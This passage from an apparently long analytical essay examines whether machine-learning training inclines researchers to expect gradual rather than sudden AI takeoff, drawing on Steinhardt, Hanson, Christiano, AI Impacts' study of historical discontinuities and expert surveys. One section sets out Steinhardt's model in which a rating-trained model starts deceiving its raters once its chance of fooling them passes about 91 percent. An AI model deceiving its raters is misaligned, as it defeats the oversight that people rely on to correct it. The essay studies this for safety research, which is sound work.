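But that outcome is few-shot learning, which Steinhardt also lists among the four breaks with the past. Both descriptions can be right. GPT-3's score on a translation test rose from 5 to 25 as the model grew from 100 million to 400 million parameters, which looks abrupt, but the number of examples that models needed had been falling for years. A researcher who tracked that number had some warning of a change that would have surprised someone who tracked only the translation scores.

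The series also draws on biology. In the mid-twentieth century, scientists known as the phage group chose to study viruses that infect bacteria, although some biologists thought they could learn little from anything so simple. The group's discoveries included restriction enzymes, which became a foundation of genetic engineering. Steinhardt concedes that all life shares an ancestry that neural networks lack, but replies that it was far from obvious beforehand that the approach would succeed.

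One reader gave a better reason for doubt, which is that the phage group already knew a good deal about humans and so had some idea of what to look for. Aliens who had seen only *E. coli* and had to work out what people are like might conclude that we reproduce by splitting in two. AI researchers are closer to the aliens, because nobody has yet seen the systems their findings must apply to. Steinhardt himself would not trust measurements of an AI that was much smarter than people and already trying to deceive them, so he thinks researchers must make sure that training never produces one.

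### Whether Philosophy has earned half the weight

Another reader noticed that all of Steinhardt's evidence for phase transitions came from Engineering, and asked whether Philosophy had ever made better predictions. Steinhardt replied, in a comment collected in LessWrong's *All of jsteinhardt's Comments + Replies*, that he considered neither approach superior. He thought machine-learning researchers by default rely about 95 percent on empirical evidence and 5 percent on philosophy, and should move to something more like an even split. He put himself at 70 percent empirical and 30 percent philosophical because he loves data, but thought the reverse equally reasonable.

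The reply contains no example of a successful prediction by the philosophers, so the objection largely stands. The historical record can justify less confidence in extrapolation, but that does not show that thought experiments deserve half the weight. In the series, thought experiments contribute most clearly by suggesting which changes researchers should look for.

In a follow-up from early 2023, *Emergent deception and emergent optimization*, Steinhardt shows how the two approaches might work together. Scaling laws predict that loss will keep falling, so an ability that would lower the loss but is still missing from current models is a good candidate to emerge. He then considers a model that learns from human ratings on a scale of 1 to 7. A good honest answer earns 6, a deception that the rater misses earns 6.5, and one that the rater catches earns 1. If p is the chance of fooling the rater,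 deception pays when

6.5p + 1(1 − p) > 6

which means that p must exceed 10/11, or about 91 percent. A model that could succeed 90 percent of the time would never try, while one that could succeed 92 percent of the time always would.

Steinhardt adds that the change would in practice be less abrupt, because some raters and questions are easier to fool than others. Suppose the chance of success is spread evenly across questions, from five points below the average to five points above it. At an average of 85 percent, the model never attempts deception. At 90 percent it does so on about 41 percent of questions, and at 95 percent on about 91 percent. A modest improvement in the underlying skill therefore produces a continuous but very steep rise in deception.

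This example is a problem for Kulveit and Shah's expectation that AI systems will deceive people clumsily before they do it well. With these ratings, the clumsy attempts would hardly ever happen. But the result depends on the penalty. If a caught deception were rated 4 instead of 1, the threshold would fall to 80 percent and developers would see more failed attempts. Developers could also test directly how well a model can fool people, which might give them years of warning.

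Steinhardt's move towards Philosophy allows a before-and-after comparison of one person, but the comparison is hard to interpret. He made the move while working in machine learning, and much of the evidence that persuaded him came from that field. He was also discussing strategy with MIRI by 2013, and he credits conversations as well as events for the change. His account suggests that machine-learning training teaches people to trust what they have observed. That habit leads them to expect gradual progress only if the progress they remember was smooth.

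Steinhardt has not settled on expecting jumps either. In a later comment, he wrote that "the jury is still out" on whether phase transitions happen in large systems, because many factors may act at once and smooth out the change. In another discussion, about whether AI coding assistants would soon push progress above its past trend, he started from the trend line. He argued that the line already included the effect of AI help, because engineers had been getting a growing amount of it for about two years.

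## The view that the expectation came from elsewhere

Many of the examples that shaped Steinhardt's expectations came from machine learning. But several of the best-known gradualists trained as researchers in other fields, and some argued for smooth progress before neural networks became the standard approach to AI. If they reached the view without training in machine learning, others could have too. Their biographies support this argument, though less clearly than their degrees alone would suggest.

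### Hanson's two careers

Hanson, who defended gradual progress against Yudkowsky in 2008, has a doctorate in social science and master's degrees in physics and philosophy. George Mason University's *Robin D. Hanson* lists nine years as a research programmer at Lockheed and NASA, and Reason's *Robin Hanson* places his AI research between 1984 and 1993. He wrote papers on Bayesian classification, in which a program uses probabilities to sort data into groups. Most people would now call that machine learning, but he did it decades before anyone published a scaling law for language models.

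Most of Hanson's case in 2008 nevertheless came from economics. In one of the posts collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), he imagines a company called UberTool, which finds a set of tools that improve one another. It keeps the improvements to itself and plans to emerge only when it can undercut most industries. Hanson thought the inventor Douglas Engelbart had come closest to trying this. Engelbart proposed in 1962 that people use computers to build better computer tools, and in 1968 his team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, video conferencing, email and hypertext. Yet the team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson concluded that good tools need "thousands of small insights" from a large community of builders and users, as well as a few key insights. Yudkowsky thought Engelbart's tools had done too little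 to improve the minds designing them.

Hanson later compared minds to cities. The land around New York is worth trillions of dollars because of how the city is organised, but nobody fully understands why it works so well. A city's success depends mostly on getting many details right, so we don't expect someone to discover a theory of cities and use it to build one that is suddenly far better than all the others. Hanson thought minds were similar and "best improve gradually" because their parts depend on each other in complicated ways.

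Hanson also drew on his experience of AI, as he had for at least ten years. In a message quoted in Yudkowsky's *Re: Singularity* (1998), he argued that if AI depended on half a dozen big insights, someone could write them all on one short page, and anyone who understood the page would be nearly as good an AI programmer as anyone else. He considered this far from true, and inferred that the field depended on many small insights that take years to learn. Yudkowsky replied that the central insight of general relativity fits in two sentences but still takes years to understand.

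In *AI Progress Estimate* (2012), Hanson guessed that the areas of AI he knew best had covered 5 to 10 percent of the distance to human ability in twenty years, with no noticeable acceleration. At that pace, the rest would take another 180 to 380 years. He put the same question to other AI researchers. According to AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey*, they generally gave figures below 10 percent for their own subfields, and only one had seen progress speed up. The survey was small and informal, but it suggests that before deep learning took over, a career in AI could leave researchers with the impression of slow, steady progress. That would support a broader version of the claim about training, in which the experience that matters is AI research of any kind.

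Later gradualists dropped much of Hanson's picture of the field. He admired Cyc, Douglas Lenat's project to enter common-sense knowledge into a computer by hand, and found it plausible that AI systems learned slowly mainly because they knew so little. If that were right, nobody could cause a sudden jump just by finding a better design. Yudkowsky called Cyc hopeless. A commenter on *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* later suggested that Hanson's model implied deep learning could not work, because the model required custom engineering for each skill. The systems that succeeded learn from data, but gradualists kept their conclusion and now support it with arguments about competition and scale. They may simply have found better reasons. But when people keep a conclusion after replacing their reasons for it, the original reasons may not have been what convinced them.

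### Christiano, the physicists and Kurzweil

In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Alexander describes the "gradualist torch" as passing from Hanson to Christiano. Christiano studied mathematics before his doctorate in learning theory, a branch of theoretical computer science that uses proofs to establish what a program can learn from a given amount of data. A student can finish a thesis in this field without training a large network. This background fits his argument from competition, which uses no results from machine learning. But he was already working at OpenAI when he published *Takeoff speeds* in 2018, so we can't tell from the essay alone whether he held the view before he had much practical experience.

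The people who gave gradualists their best-known curves also came largely from outside machine learning. The 2020 scaling-law paper had ten authors, and at least four of them, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish, Tom Henighan and Dario Amodei, had doctorates in physics. Physicists are used to looking for simple formulas that hold over many orders of magnitude, which may explain why they looked for one in language models and trusted it when they found it. However, physicists also learn to expect abrupt changes, such as water freezing at a definite temperature. The group also found its formula by training hundreds of models. Amodei had been working with neural networks for at least four years by then, so machine learning could still have influenced what he expected, despite his physics degree.

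The futurist Ray Kurzweil was extrapolating smooth curves well before any of this. His 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* used the exponential growth of computing power to forecast decades ahead. Kurzweil had become known in the 1970s for machines that read printed text, an early form of pattern recognition, so he too had some experience close to machine learning. But the trend he relied on was in hardware, and it was an unreliable guide to what people would do with that hardware. He expected that by 2009 people would commonly use telephones that translated as they spoke, and that drivers on long journeys would let the road's sensors steer. In 2008, Hanson looked over a list of these forecasts and thought the results would not look good for Kurzweil.

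Hanson, the leading gradualist of 2008, also made long extrapolations, and economic history led him to expect growth far faster than any before. He counted at most three times when mutually improving tools had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy, and he used that pattern to estimate the effect of the next such change. Yudkowsky understood his estimate to be an economy that doubles every month, or grows about 4,000-fold a year. Yudkowsky objected that the next big innovation might be a self-improving AI or just a series of drugs that each added five IQ points, and that the same growth rate could not fit both. With the drugs, he could believe in a doubling time of about seven years. He called assuming the same rate either way "sheer Kurzweilian thinking", which treats the graph as the fundamental reality. Hanson answered that his figure was an overall estimate and that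 he did not claim the growth rate would be the same whichever innovation came next.

### Jumps in the history of technology

People can also become gradualists by studying other technologies. AI Impacts set out to find how often technologies advance in sudden jumps, so that forecasters could start from that rate and adjust it for whatever is special about AI. It offered $50 to $500 for strong historical examples of sudden progress. Discover reported that its founders came from MIRI and the University of California, Berkeley, so some of this evidence about ordinary progress came from people close to MIRI, the organisation best known for expecting a jump in AI.

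For its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, updated until 2020), AI Impacts collected possible jumps from its researchers' own knowledge, online searches and outside suggestions. It then looked for related measures with usable historical data, such as the height of the tallest structure. For each new data point, the researchers extended the earlier trend and calculated how many years early the progress had arrived. Suppose a measure stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by 2 units a year. If a new invention takes it to 800, the 200-unit gain is 100 years of progress in 5 years, so the discontinuity is 95 years.

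The researchers called a discontinuity moderate if it exceeded 10 years and large if it exceeded 100. They also judged whether the earlier trend was clear enough for the new point to fall well outside any plausible continuation of it, and called such cases robust. In 38 trends they found 88 discontinuities, of which 39 were large. Only 14 were both large and robust, and ten events produced all of them. These are some of the ten:

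| Event | Measure | Years of progress at once |
|---|---|---|
| First nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power for a given weight | about 7,000 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | about 500 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | The same | 351 |
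| Paris Gun, 1918 | Greatest altitude of a man-made object | 227 |
| A new ceramic superconductor, 1987 | Highest temperature of superconduction | 140 |

Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, reported that 12 of the 38 trends, or 32 percent, had at least one large, robust discontinuity. The average rate was about 0.1 percent per trend per year, which would give another technology trend about a 2 percent chance of such a jump in twenty years. The researchers had looked for trends likely to contain jumps, so they treated the frequency as a loose upper bound. *A prior for technological discontinuities* separately covered 50 technologies and found big jumps in 12. Its author guessed that about four would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, and thought even that might be too many.

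The data can also be read as a rate per data point instead of the low annual rate. About 1.4 percent of new data points were large, robust discontinuities. If AI produced 50 new records in twenty years and each had that chance independently, the chance of at least one such jump would be about 50 percent. The appropriate rate depends on whether jumps become more likely as time passes or as people invent more things. The choice matters for AI because researchers produce new records quickly. Grace also found that these jumps accounted for 14 percent of the progress in an average trend.

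Measuring jumps in years of progress makes them hard to find in a fast-moving field. Explosives had become only about four times as powerful for their weight over a thousand years when the first nuclear weapons multiplied that figure by more than 2,000. In a technology that doubles every year, the same increase would equal only about eleven years of progress, barely enough to count as a moderate discontinuity. A sudden increase in AI ability could therefore matter enormously without meeting AI Impacts' standard for a large jump.

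The result also depends on which curve the researcher extends. The steamship *Great Eastern*, launched in 1858, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. Against an exponential trend in British warship size, it was about 400 years early. But warship size had grown more like a hyperbola, a curve that rises ever more steeply towards infinity at a definite date, in this case the late 1860s. Against that curve, the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years early. About forty years passed before anyone built a larger ship, which shows that a smooth curve can hide a jump and still predict later progress very badly.

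Some of the jumps came from gradual progress that reached a threshold. Aircraft became faster and flew farther for years while ships held the record for crossing the Atlantic. When planes could fly the roughly 1,600 miles without stopping, the record jumped because it suddenly reflected years of improvement in their speed. Grace thought someone watching the speed of rockets could have similarly predicted the jump produced by intercontinental missiles. This supports gradualists who say that a jump usually has visible forerunners, provided people watch the right measure and not just the record itself.

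Two other patterns are relevant to AI. Measures of product features, such as the size of a ship, averaged 4.6 discontinuities per trend, compared with 0.7 for other measures. This broadly fits Christiano's argument, since people work hardest to improve what they value most. But 15 trends changed speed sharply at least once, and in 14 of them one of those changes coincided with a discontinuity. If this pattern is real, a jump often begins a period of faster progress. Grace described it as a quick observation that still needed checking.

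The only two AI trends in the study, chess ratings and image recognition, had no discontinuity of more than ten years. AI Impacts wrote in *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (2018) that it knew of no compelling reason to expect a large jump in AI beyond the "extremely low base rate for all technologies". Grace's final count made her think jumps were more common than she had believed, though still not very common. So historical evidence can lead someone to gradualism without any experience of training models, and further evidence can weaken that view. This doesn't show how many people in AI safety actually formed their expectations this way. Alexander cites Grace's examples in support of Christiano but notes that Christiano gave no specific ones himself.

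### Machine-learning researchers and sudden change

Ilya Sutskever, who helped to create AlexNet and co-founded OpenAI, took the possibility of a sudden takeoff seriously. That should be rare among people with so much training in machine learning if the training strongly favours gradualism. In a January 2016 email that OpenAI later published, he discussed an essay by Alexander on whether AI research should be open. He accepted that if a "hard takeoff" was coming and safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, sharing everything would help an unscrupulous developer with enough hardware. He concluded that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. For some time, OpenAI also pictured the arrival of AGI as a discontinuous moment, although machine-learning researchers did much of its work.

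In a 2011 interview on LessWrong, Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, expected people to take a human-level system well beyond human ability before it began to improve itself. He thought self-improvement might then be very fast, or might prove impossible because extra computing power could bring sharply diminishing returns.

Sutskever described what would follow from a jump without predicting one, and Legg left open whether one would happen. Both men also knew the earlier entrants' arguments, which could have offset any effect of their machine-learning training. Their statements are good evidence that the training doesn't stop people from considering sudden takeoff, but they don't help much in judging whether it makes people somewhat less likely to expect one.

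Machine-learning concepts can also support an argument for jumps in AI progress. *My Thoughts on Takeoff Speeds* uses the idea of a loss landscape, in which each possible setting of a model's adjustable numbers is a location and the loss is the height of the ground there. Training moves the model downhill in small steps, each in the steepest direction it can find nearby. Evolution also takes small steps, yet human abilities appeared quickly by evolutionary standards. The essay infers that the landscape of intelligence contains some cliffs. A process that always looks for the steepest way down is more likely to go over a cliff than one heading somewhere else, so developers who aim directly at intelligence might see faster change than evolution did, which is the opposite of what Christiano had argued.

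The effect of choosing the steepest direction can be very large. For a model with n adjustable numbers, a small step in a random direction typically changes the loss by only

1/√n

times as much as a step of the same length straight downhill. With a million numbers, that is one thousandth. Direct optimisation is therefore very good at finding steep slopes where they exist, but this doesn't show that the landscape has any cliffs. The essay's evidence for them is human evolution, and one reader thought Christiano's objection to that comparison still held. The descent could have been continuous, and merely fast by evolution's standards.

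The essay makes a better point about what developers optimise. Christiano expects usefulness to rise steadily because developers aim at it, but in practice they train models on narrow substitutes such as game scores, and nobody has a direct measure of general intelligence. If progress on the substitutes doesn't track progress in general ability, general ability could still jump. The essay concludes only that human evolution is weak evidence for discontinuity, and that most of the answer has to come from understanding intelligence itself. It uses the same basic picture of training that every machine-learning student learns, but finds in it a reason to expect sudden jumps.

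### Mathematical habits and "clicking"

In *Continuity Assumptions*, Kulveit suggests that the disagreement has an earlier source. He guesses that people's intuitions about continuity come more from "how people do maths" than from specific observations about the world. He compares these intuitions to a neural network trained on a lifetime of scientific and mathematical reasoning, so one more example hardly changes them, and clever people can usually interpret an awkward observation to fit what they already believe. He also thinks people who assume continuity in takeoff tend to assume it elsewhere, for example in how general an AI's reasoning becomes. One would expect this if the assumption came from a broad habit of thought.

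A reader of AI Impacts' study gave a small example of how this might happen. When they returned to the study after two years, they were surprised to find that they had misremembered its result as "discontinuities barely happen at all", with nuclear weapons as a doubtful exception. The study had found ten large, robust discontinuities. The reader did not know where the mistaken impression had come from, and a single lapse of memory could have many causes.

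Kulveit's evidence is thin. He points out that Christiano's 2018 essay and the 2021 debate with Yudkowsky show very little progress towards agreement, despite years of discussion between the two. Another reader doubted that they had discussed takeoff between those dates. Kulveit also doesn't explain which way of doing mathematics leads to which expectation. Mathematical training in general can't explain the difference, because Christiano has it and so did many of the earlier entrants who expected a jump. Mathematics also provides examples of both kinds of change. One commenter noted that a system can change continuously over time, yet a slight change to a parameter can make its long-run outcome jump. For example, moving a ball's release point slightly from one side of a ridge to the other changes which valley it rolls into.

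In 2018, a reader discussing *Takeoff speeds* online raised a more personal version of the idea. The reader wrote that Christiano did not seem to have an intuitive grasp of "things clicking", the experience of understanding something all at once after a period of confusion, and added, "I am very much a person of the click." Someone who learns this way might find it natural that an AI could suddenly gain a crucial piece of understanding, while a person whose understanding builds up evenly might expect the same of machines.

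This is plausible, and such a difference could also influence which career a person chooses. But the reader was guessing about Christiano's mind from an essay, and nobody in the exchange checked in a larger group whether how people learn is related to what they expect from AI. Sudden insight is also familiar in many fields. A mathematician may be stuck on a proof for weeks and then see the answer in a minute, so Christiano has presumably experienced it too.

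The same discussion also suggests that these intuitions can change. The reader who mentioned clicking had become less confident in continuous takeoff, because such a careful essay had proved less convincing than expected. Another reader had become more confident in it after noticing for the first time that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for general intelligence. Christiano was not surprised by the mixed response, saying that people who already knew his views should move away from them about half the time when they heard his arguments.

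### A few founders and hundreds of later entrants

The biographies show that people can become gradualists by several routes, but they can't show which route most people took. McAleese estimates that AI safety had about 600 full-time technical researchers in 2025, and this argument rests on fewer than ten well-known people. Those people may also be less influenced by their training than a typical researcher, because people become known for views about takeoff partly by thinking about it independently.

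Suppose, as a made-up example, that half of all researchers would be gradualists without any machine-learning training, and that the training raises the share to 70 percent. Among 600 researchers with the training, 420 would be gradualists, of whom 300 would have held the view anyway and 120 would hold it because of the training. Finding several famous gradualists without the training would not be surprising, even though the training had changed the minds of 120 people. But the training would not be the main reason for gradualism in the field.

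Training could also help spread a view that it did not create. A new researcher who reads Christiano's essay after years of watching loss fall may find the conclusion obvious, while a philosopher reading it at the same time may ask for more argument. The belief comes from the essay, but the training makes it easier to accept. Hanson's economics and Kurzweil's charts would then explain where parts of the argument came from, but not why it became popular when it did.

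The timing fits more than one explanation. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress* describes the change in arguments about AI safety as mainly a loss of confidence in a discontinuous takeoff, with the basic assumptions left largely in place. That change happened while ML-trained researchers were entering the field and people were reading essays by Christiano and AI Impacts. If the essays were the main cause, mathematicians and philosophers already in the field should have moved towards gradualism at about the same time, whereas if ML training was the main cause, the shift should have come mostly from the new arrivals.

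## Do machine-learning researchers expect gradual progress more than others do?

If training in machine learning makes people expect gradual progress, ML-trained researchers should expect it more often than similar people without the training. In several surveys of machine-learning researchers, most respondents doubted that AI would far surpass human level within two years of reaching it, but a large minority took the possibility seriously. However, the biggest surveys had no comparison group from outside AI research, and their questions were about the speed of progress, not its continuity.

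### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts has asked AI researchers almost the same questions since 2016. The first round went to 1,634 people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, and 352 (21 percent) responded, according to *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017). The second round, the *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (AI Impacts, 2022), went to about 4,271 authors from the same conferences and drew 738 responses (17 percent). In October 2023 the team widened the survey to six conferences and journals and offered each person $50. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports 2,778 responses (15 percent). Each person received a random selection of questions, so just under 300 people answered each of the 2023 questions about takeoff. AI Impacts ran a fourth round in 2024, and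 its methods *FAQ* said the results would follow.

All three published rounds used the term "high-level machine intelligence" for unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Three questions dealt with what happens after that:

- **Superintelligence.** Assuming that such machines will exist at some point, how likely is it that machine intelligence will be "vastly better than humans at all professions" within two years, and within thirty? The question counted AI as vastly better if it was either vastly more capable or vastly cheaper.
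- **Explosive progress.** On the same assumption, how likely is it that machine intelligence will dramatically speed up technological improvement worldwide, for example by a factor of ten, within two years, and within thirty?
- **The feedback argument.** Suppose AI does nearly all research and development. Some people argue that improvements in AI will then speed up further improvements, and that in less than five years this could make technological progress more than ten times faster. How likely is this argument to be broadly correct?

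The median answers hardly changed in seven years:

| Median answer | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI vastly better than people within 2 years | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| AI vastly better than people within 30 years | 50% | 60% | 60% |
| Explosive progress within 2 years | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Explosive progress within 30 years | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Feedback argument broadly correct | 41–60% | 41–60% | 41–60% |

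Over the same period, researchers came to expect human-level AI much sooner. In 2022 they gave even odds of high-level machine intelligence by 2060, and a year later, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, by 2047. If their views on takeoff came mainly from watching AI improve, those views might have changed that year too. But people tend to give probabilities in round numbers, so the median could have stayed at 10 percent even if many of the individual answers changed.

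The medians also obscure wide disagreement among the machine-learning researchers, whose training had not produced a consensus against an intelligence explosion. In 2016, the middle half of the answers ran from 1 to 25 percent for superintelligence within two years, and from 5 to 50 percent for explosive progress. About a quarter of the researchers therefore thought it at least as likely as not that technology would start to advance about ten times faster within two years of human-level AI. In the same year, 29 percent considered the feedback argument likely or quite likely to be correct, and about half considered it unlikely or quite unlikely. In 2022, those shares were 33 percent and 46 percent.

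### Why these answers don't measure continuity

A gradualist who expects AI to double in ability every month could give a very high answer to the question about superintelligence. Someone who expects a sudden jump to human level, followed by decades of little progress, might answer close to zero. So the answers don't reliably distinguish people who expect gradual progress from people who expect jumps.

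The questions also cover only what happens after AI meets the definition, so they miss any earlier jump. An AI that beats people at every task except one does not meet it, so by the time a system does, AI may already be far beyond people at nearly everything else. Someone who agrees with Christiano that AI will transform the economy well before the most capable systems arrive might give a low probability to a further tenfold speed-up because much of the acceleration would already have happened. Including "vastly cheaper" causes another problem, since a fall in the price of computing could make AI vastly cheaper than people without making it more intelligent.

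One of the 2022 questions bears more directly on feedback. AI Impacts asked respondents to imagine that researchers had put only half as much effort into AI over the past decade, and the median respondent thought there would have been 25 percent less progress. Suppose that the rate of progress is proportional to effort raised to some power λ. Then

0.5^λ = 0.75

which gives λ ≈ 0.415. To make progress ten times faster, the effort would have to grow by a factor of 10^(1/0.415), or about 260. Replacing every human researcher with an equally good machine would therefore achieve very little unless the machines were far more numerous or faster. This doesn't rule out an explosion, because people can copy software cheaply, and it stretches an answer about halving effort to a much larger change. But it suggests why someone could accept that AI will do AI research and still doubt that progress will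 explode.

The wording of a question can greatly change people's forecasts. In 2023, some respondents were asked how many years it would take for high-level machine intelligence to have a 50 percent chance of existing, and their combined forecast was 17 years. Others were asked for the probability after fixed numbers of years, and their combined forecast reached 50 percent after 34 years. In 2016, respondents gave a 50 percent chance that AI would outperform people at all tasks within 45 years, but they gave the same chance that machines would be able to do all human jobs within 122 years. A difference between machine-learning researchers and, say, philosophers would therefore mean little if the two groups had answered differently worded questions.

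### Years in the field and the experience of acceleration

If machine-learning training has a lasting effect on people's forecasts, longer experience might strengthen it. The surveys offer a rough check, though only for forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive. In 2016, neither the years since researchers started their doctorates nor their citation counts predicted their answers. In 2023, Grace and colleagues again found no significant effect of time in the field.

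Where respondents took their first degree made a much larger difference. In 2016, those who studied in Asia gave even odds of high-level machine intelligence within 30 years, compared with 74 years for those who studied in North America. In 2023, respondents from Asian universities still expected it 11 years earlier than everyone else. People with similar research careers can evidently have very different expectations, and some of the difference may predate their careers. But everyone in these samples had already published AI research, so the surveys could not detect an effect that occurs in the first year or two of training.

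In the 2016 survey, about two thirds of researchers said that progress in machine learning had been faster in the second half of their career, and only about a tenth said it had been faster in the first half. The median career was six years. Most respondents in 2023 also said that progress in their area had sped up. Most of the AI researchers Hanson questioned informally some years earlier reported no acceleration. If people project their own experience forward, researchers trained during the deep-learning boom should expect progress to keep getting faster, while those Hanson questioned should have expected it to stay slow. Acceleration can be continuous, so these reports don't count against gradualism, but they don't fit the idea that machine-learning training teaches people to expect modest, even steps.

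### Interviews and smaller surveys

Vael Gates interviewed 97 machine-learning researchers in February and March 2022, and selected 92 of them from submissions to the two conferences that AI Impacts had used. Three quarters said at some point in the interview that people would eventually build advanced general AI. Among the 22 percent who thought it would never happen, the most common reason was that they couldn't see it coming from current progress. This reasoning resembles the mistake Yudkowsky attributed to AI experts of judging the future by today's tools. It is evidence that some researchers extrapolate from what they see at work, although these researchers concluded that AGI would never arrive.

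The interviews were mainly about when AGI would arrive and whether it would be dangerous, so they don't show how many of the researchers were gradualists. Gates also chose some questions based on how interested each person seemed, which makes the percentages hard to compare. However, when Gates followed up with participants five or six months later, 51 percent reported that the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs. If a single conversation can change what an experienced researcher believes about advanced AI, the arguments researchers have heard could also explain much of what looks like an effect of training.

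Researchers may also be poor judges of what their own field believes. In *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) asked people who work on language processing whether scaled-up versions of existing techniques would be enough to solve practically any important problem in the field. Only 17 percent agreed, but respondents had guessed that 47 percent would. This gap is a reason to distrust casual claims about what machine-learning researchers think, even when a machine-learning researcher makes them. The respondents had watched language models improve with scale for several years, and most did not conclude that scale would be sufficient.

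*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) compares the views of people in different jobs. Severin Field emailed a survey to 1,090 people, mostly authors at a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 (about 10 percent) responded. About two thirds were academics, 16 percent worked in industry, and 9 percent were AI safety researchers. Respondents rated nine statements from 1 to 5, with 5 meaning strong agreement. None of the statements was about takeoff, but one was that existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI, which Field defined as AI better at scientific research than the best human scientists. Average agreement with that statement was 3.57 among safety researchers, 2.40 among academics, and 2.29 among industry researchers.

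If working with machine-learning systems taught people to extrapolate from present methods to AGI, academics and industry researchers, who were slightly more familiar with technical machine-learning concepts, should have agreed more strongly than safety researchers did. Some respondents explicitly rejected extrapolation. After Field had them read a short passage about AI, one complained that such writers "extrapolate naively from a graph", and another compared the reasoning with Kurzweil's use of Moore's law.

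But the comparison rests on very few people. All nine averages for safety researchers are multiples of one seventh, after rounding, which suggests that only about seven of them rated the statements. If one of the seven had answered 1 instead of 5, the average would have been 0.57 lower. Most of the safety researchers had also taken part in the same fellowship in Cambridge, so they may have shared reading lists and friends as well as a profession.

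Field describes the divide in the survey as related to Steinhardt's division between Engineering and Philosophy, but distinct from it. One group of beliefs treats AI as a tool that people can control, and the other as an agent that they may not be able to control. People who knew more of the vocabulary of AI safety tended towards the second. One such term was "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with different goals will tend to seek the same means, such as staying switched on. Knowing the term had a correlation of −0.23 with agreeing that catastrophic risks are overstated, which, when squared, means that familiarity with it accounts for only about 5 percent of the variation in the answers. Field suggests that some sceptics may not know the arguments. People who already worry about AI may also be more likely to read about it.

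The survey included a small experiment that could have helped distinguish between these explanations. Field randomly assigned each person one of four passages, ranging from an argument by Stuart Russell to a news article that didn't mention AGI. Concern about risk rose slightly afterwards, but the data were too weak to show that the reading caused this. Only 87 people continued past this stage, and a short passage is a much weaker influence than a long conversation or years on a forum. The result is therefore compatible with the lasting changes that Gates's interviewees reported.

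### Comparisons with economists and forecasters

Newer projects include people from outside AI research. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict future events, runs a panel of computer scientists, economists and technologists. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, the institute's 2025 report on the panel, describes monthly surveys that also cover the general public. This is promising because the institute can ask people with different training the same question, then survey them again later.

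The best-known question so far from the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel is a poor test of continuity. The institute described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI by 2030, and the average expert gave the rapid one a figure of 23 percent. According to *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), the question asked what percentage of panelists would choose each scenario as the best match at the end of 2030. The institute initially presented the answers as the probabilities of the scenarios, and later corrected its wording. The two can differ considerably. For example, everyone on the panel might be certain that AI will end up somewhere between the moderate and rapid descriptions, and expect 23 percent of their colleagues to call the result rapid, without anyone giving the rapid scenario a 23 percent probability. The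 scenarios also describe where AI will be in 2030, which it could reach smoothly or in a single jump.

Numerical forecasts have the same problem. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert predicted that the best score on a set of hard programming problems would be 14 percent in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. A model reached 33 percent soon after the survey closed. Figures for two dates can't show whether the experts expected a steady climb between them, even though the forecast looks gradual.

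Between October 2025 and February 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute (2026) also worked with several US universities and the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago to collect forecasts of AI's economic effects. It compared the forecasts of 69 economists, 52 AI experts from industry and policy, 38 people with strong forecasting records, and 401 members of the public. Some of the AI experts may never have trained a model, so they are only a rough stand-in for ML-trained researchers. Economists and AI experts may also agree about what AI will be able to do but disagree about how quickly businesses will use it. Both groups are small enough that, if half of all economists and half of all AI experts held some view, chance alone could easily produce a gap of up to about 18 percentage points between the two samples.

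METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran a pilot with the same institute on a subject closer to takeoff. They asked 8 specialists in AI forecasting and 10 "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of predicting events, how much AI research might accelerate under several hypothetical conditions. Unlike in the larger surveys, both groups answered the same questions. But with only 18 people, the pilot is more useful for finding good questions than for measuring differences between professions. The specialists in AI forecasting also may not have trained in machine learning.

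More recent evidence suggests that many people in AI now take a fast takeoff seriously. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warned of "a real risk that capability development rapidly accelerates" beyond people's ability to understand or control the systems. The signatories include Pachocki and Jared Kaplan, both prominent in the development of large language models. The introduction to Ramez Naam's *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026) describes belief in a fast takeoff as widespread among AI researchers, entrepreneurs and people in AI safety. Sandle's *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (2026) reports a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping work on the most advanced systems.

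None of this shows what a typical researcher expects. People chose whether to sign the statement, the remark about widespread belief is an impression, and someone can want AI development to slow down without expecting a jump. Fearing rapid acceleration doesn't make someone less of a gradualist either. But if opinion has moved a long way since the 2023 medians, it moved among people who had already finished their training, so recent events and arguments would be more likely causes than anything they learned as students.

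### Telling training from self-selection

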